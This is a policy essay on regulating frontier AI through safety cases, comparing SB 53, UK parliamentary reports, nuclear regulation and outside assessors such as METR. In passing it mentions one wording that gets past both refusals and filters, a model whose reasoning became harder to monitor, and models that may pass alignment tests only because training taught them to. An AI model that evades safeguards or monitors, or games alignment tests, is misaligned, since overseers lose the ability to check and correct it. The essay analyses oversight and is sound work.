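California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

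SB 53 requires a safety framework and some of the evidence for a safety case, but not a full safety case. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It does not set an acceptable probability for one. A developer could therefore comply by publishing its policy and test results, without arguing that the remaining risk is low enough.

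*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law therefore lets companies design their own risk management, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. Later laws can then draw on what the state learns.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident and is setting up an office for this work inside its financial regulator. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

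Britain's Factories Act also left the details to firms, but it set them a mandatory goal of securely fencing dangerous machinery. California's approach, applied to factories, would require them to publish their fencing policies and report any accidents. This is much better than secrecy, and it lets critics cite a company's policy when the company breaks it, but it does little about a policy that was too weak to begin with.

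California's penalties are also far smaller than Europe's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of €1.5 billion.

### Britain's missing regulator

Britain has AISI but no law on frontier AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an April 2026 answer in which a minister restated the government's view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. This works reasonably well for downstream risks, since a medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool in a hospital. But someone who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen at home does not fall under any industry's regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates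 them.

On 18 November a House of Commons committee went much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and most of them would obstruct anyone trying to use safety cases:

- Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable, so a company cannot know what its top claim has to establish.
- AISI has no statutory power to get access to models.
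- Nobody independent has to verify what companies claim about safety.
- Companies do not have to supply safety evidence before release.
- Controls on training and on use inside the company are insufficient.
- No public body has the power to halt a deployment.

The committee praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents. If AISI thought a model was dangerous and the company disagreed, the company would currently decide whether to act.

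The committee's remedies include targeted laws on known risks and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty resembles Lord Robens's principle that those who create a risk must control it. Safety cases suit such a duty well because they give a company a way to show that it has met it. Enforcement would be harder than in a British factory because, as the committee notes, firms based in the US and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could regulate what these firms sell in Britain, but it has little power over how they train a model in California, and people in Britain can download a model with public weights without a British seller.

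The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, responded to some of this on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed four principles for international discussion: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". These are only principles so far, and none gives AISI a new power.

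### How a nuclear regulator judges a case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, has years of experience with work that an AI regulator would have to learn. Its powers come largely from the site licence. One standard condition requires the operator to have proper arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and another lets ONR order the operator to shut down a plant. ONR also uses hold points, which are stages the operator may not pass without permission, such as loading the first fuel.

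Inspectors check only the parts of a case that matter most, comparing them with ONR's published assessment principles. They then send the company written questions, and raise a formal issue if the answers leave a serious problem unresolved. In 2009, inspectors did this with the control systems of the EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point. The system that ran the reactor from day to day and the one that protected it in an emergency were too closely connected, so a single fault might have disabled both. The designers separated them further and added a backup that does not use computers.

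An AI inspector would need to find the same kind of flaw. For example, a company might count refusals and filters as two layers of protection even though the same wording gets past both. The nuclear inspectors could insist on a change because the designers needed their acceptance. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers also found a serious flaw, but they could only publish their finding.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in advance roughly how much risk it will tolerate. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, it expects a new plant to keep the yearly probability below one in 100,000. Once the probability is below one in ten million, inspectors do not normally ask for further reductions. Between the two figures, the operator has to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. A company that reports its risk only as "low" could not use this scheme, because an inspector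 could not compare "low" with either figure.

The comparison between nuclear and AI regulation is weakest on time. The assessment of the EPR reactor design took about five years. If AI ability doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in five years, an increase of about 33,000-fold. An AI regulator therefore can't copy the length of a nuclear review, but it could copy the hold points. Inspectors who had followed a model since before training would have much less to read when the company wanted to release it.

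One speaker in a June 2026 House of Lords debate observed that early nuclear innovation took place in government laboratories, whereas AI innovation takes place in private companies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A government that built its own reactors already employed people who understood them, but an AI regulator has to hire AI experts away from the companies it will regulate or train its own.

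### Who needs to read an AI case

No single expert could assess a whole safety case for a frontier model. The table shows which skills are needed to examine which parts of the case.

| Expertise | What it examines | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Whether the tests would have revealed the ability | Was the score still rising when elicitation stopped? |
| Computer security | Hacking risk models, containment and theft of the weights | Could the model reach the internet through a tool meant for something else? |
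| Biology | Whether the proxy tasks stand in for real laboratory work | Does a high score on a troubleshooting quiz mean that a novice would succeed at the bench? |
| Statistics | What the results can and cannot rule out | Are these 60 failures really 60 observations, or only six? |
| Safety engineering | The structure of the argument and its missing assumptions | Which single mistake would defeat both the inability claim and the safeguards? |
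| Forecasting | The validity period | What happens to the end date if ability doubles twice as fast? |
| Knowledge of criminals and terrorists | How many people would try, and how long they would persist | Why assume that only 5% would keep going for 60 hours? |

The last row matters because the earlier estimate of the risk from biological attacks depended heavily on the share of attackers who persist. It is easy to leave out, since it has nothing to do with AI. Police and intelligence agencies are the most likely to know that figure, but they may be unable to tell a company. This is one of the better reasons for the state to do some of the assessment.

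Unglamorous skills such as questionnaire design can be just as useful. METR's strongest objections to Anthropic's survey of its own staff were about the answer options and the follow-up, problems that any competent questionnaire designer could have spotted.

Capability tests also become too easy as models improve. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. To do that by testing alone, it would have needed more hard tasks. A regulator would have to keep paying people to build new tests as well as to run them.

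### Staff and money

The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but the Office also promotes AI in Europe, and only some of its staff work on the safety of the most capable models. AISI said that year that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. ONR has roughly 700 staff.

| | ONR | EU AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the operators, through fees | The EU budget | British taxpayers |
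| When does it see the evidence? | Before operation, by law | Normally at release | Before release, if the company agrees |
| Can it stop the activity? | Yes | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn | No |
| Who says how much risk is acceptable? | ONR publishes targets | The company | Nobody has |

The AI bodies are much smaller than ONR, but ONR has only about 20 people for each of the roughly 35 licensed sites it oversees. AISI has about as many technical staff for each of the five or six leading developers. The comparison is crude because AISI's researchers don't spend their days reviewing safety cases, but it suggests that an adequate regulator need not be enormous.

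The estimated workload supports the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about six person-months. The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. If a regulator needed five person-months per case, and five developers each submitted four cases twice a year, the 40 reviews would occupy about 17 people full time. If the cases had to be redone every ten weeks, reviewing them would take a little over 40 people. Building tests would add considerably to the workload, but the total cost would still be small compared with that of training a frontier model, and the companies could pay for it through fees, as nuclear operators do.

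A regulator would find it harder to recruit the right 40 people than to pay them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one person has moved to the California office that receives reports under SB 53, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. A regulator that loses most such candidates to AI companies will have to rely on those companies to explain their own evidence.

### What outsiders get to see

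METR has had more access to a leading AI company than almost any other outsider, and its agreements with Anthropic in 2026 varied widely.

| Published | Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | The report, a non-public supplement and written questions to staff | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| September | Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
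| October | Misalignment, August report | Only the internal version of the report | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| November | AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks inside the company | Redaction, used on most of the key evidence |

The September terms are from METR (2026) and the October terms are from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic cut nothing from the reviews for which METR had relatively little access, and a great deal from the one for which METR had the most. This is roughly what one should expect, since people with deep access see what a company most wants to keep secret. But it means that giving assessors more access may not give everyone else better evidence.

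Some redactions are justified, since helping rivals speed up their research would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. METR notes that a few of the redacted items were hard to describe without giving them away. It also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. Publication might therefore not have settled the argument, but it would have let other researchers join it. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could at least see everything without the company's consent. Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham, who replied that even people in the leading companies were telling him intervention was needed.

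Companies can also withhold a model altogether. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but AISI had no say in either. In May 2024, according to Wired-Gov, MPs were already concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before deployment. In September 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing.

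An outsider with full access can still depend on the company's definitions. Martino Lena's examples include OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes, a value judgement presented in the system card as an ordinary choice of method. Another is OpenAI's release of Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More expert testers could measure the loss more precisely, but they could not determine how much is acceptable.

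She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle when developers must make such choices, and that each company report what it decided at each point and why. The Office could then see which companies are outliers. This would be cheap and could begin with documents already public. It would make it much easier for other people to object to a bad choice, though a company could still make one and explain it fluently.

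### Outside assessors

One option is to leave the checking to independent organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR now has "employee-like access" to the company, and that Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such assessors already exist, can hire quickly and don't need a new law. They can also compare evidence from several companies, which makes them better placed to notice when one has an unusually weak case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, for example, covered four companies, and METR drew on it when it assessed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

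Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Anthropic's own conditions for independence are less strict, and include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially.

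Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because it cannot stop a release. The objection to METR's ties to developers is harder to act on, since nearly everyone who understands frontier models knows people who build them. In METR's favor, it has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. A law could fix the worst of these problems by requiring an assessment, forbidding vetoes and having someone other than the company choose the assessor.

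Although Cotra (2026) works at METR, she thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", as she writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors check claims against a standard, but AI companies do not usually make structured claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to. If she is right, certification would be premature, and assessors should spend their time making the evidence public. Requiring safety cases would help, because a company would have to state a claim, but it would not supply the missing measurement methods.

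### Examiners inside the company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to Martino Lena, and Burnham has suggested something similar. The main advantage is that evaluators would see models before release, as well as models the company never plans to release. They could also watch how staff use a safeguard, which no document can show, and would notice sooner when a safety case had expired.

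The comparison with banks omits that bank supervisors work for the state and can give orders. Even that authority is sometimes insufficient. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had identified many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Examiners who share an office with the people they examine may also come to adopt their views. Rotating examiners between companies would help, although each company would worry about what information they took to the next one. Giving more people access to a company's secrets also gives foreign intelligence services more people they could recruit.

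### Compulsory government tests

Governments could test every frontier model themselves before release. In the US this already happens voluntarily. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's testing centre access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Government testers can use secret information about attacks and give every company's model the same test. Making the tests compulsory would prevent any company from doing what Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

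However, tests supply only part of a safety case. A model may pass because the testers had too little time or because the tests were too easy to show what it can do, and the company could advertise the result as official approval. Compulsory testing also needs a rule about which models to test. European and Californian law both start from the amount of computation used in training, but METR found that faster growth in computation did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A rule based on computation alone could miss a dangerous model trained with little computation.

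Secrecy is another difficulty. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the White House has not published its new voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and only the participating companies will know the details. Keeping the attack scenarios secret is sensible, but if the standards for passing are secret too, the public cannot tell whether a review is strict or a formality.

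### A regulator that sets the thresholds

Under all the arrangements so far, a company could still decide for itself how much risk is too much. The Commons committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must make this decision. The case for this is strong, because a company that gains from a release should not decide how many deaths other people should risk for that release. A common threshold would also let people compare companies, and would stop them from lowering their standards because a rival had.

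Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast. Her objection applies mostly to capability thresholds, such as a score on a biology test, which can go out of date in months. A threshold set too low would block useful models, and one set too high would give companies official permission to release dangerous ones. A limit on the probability of a given number of deaths would last much longer, as ONR's targets have, but nobody can yet measure whether an AI model meets such a limit.

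A regulator could define the harms and the tolerable level of risk, and leave each company to propose its own capability thresholds and argue that staying below them keeps the risk within the limit. Inspectors would challenge that argument and could refuse permission if it failed. For a while, the probabilities would be little better than educated guesses, and some companies would fail to make their case simply because the science is immature. The regulator would still have to publish and defend a numerical risk limit, because without one an inspector could tell a company that its evidence is weak but would have no basis for saying that the risk is too high.
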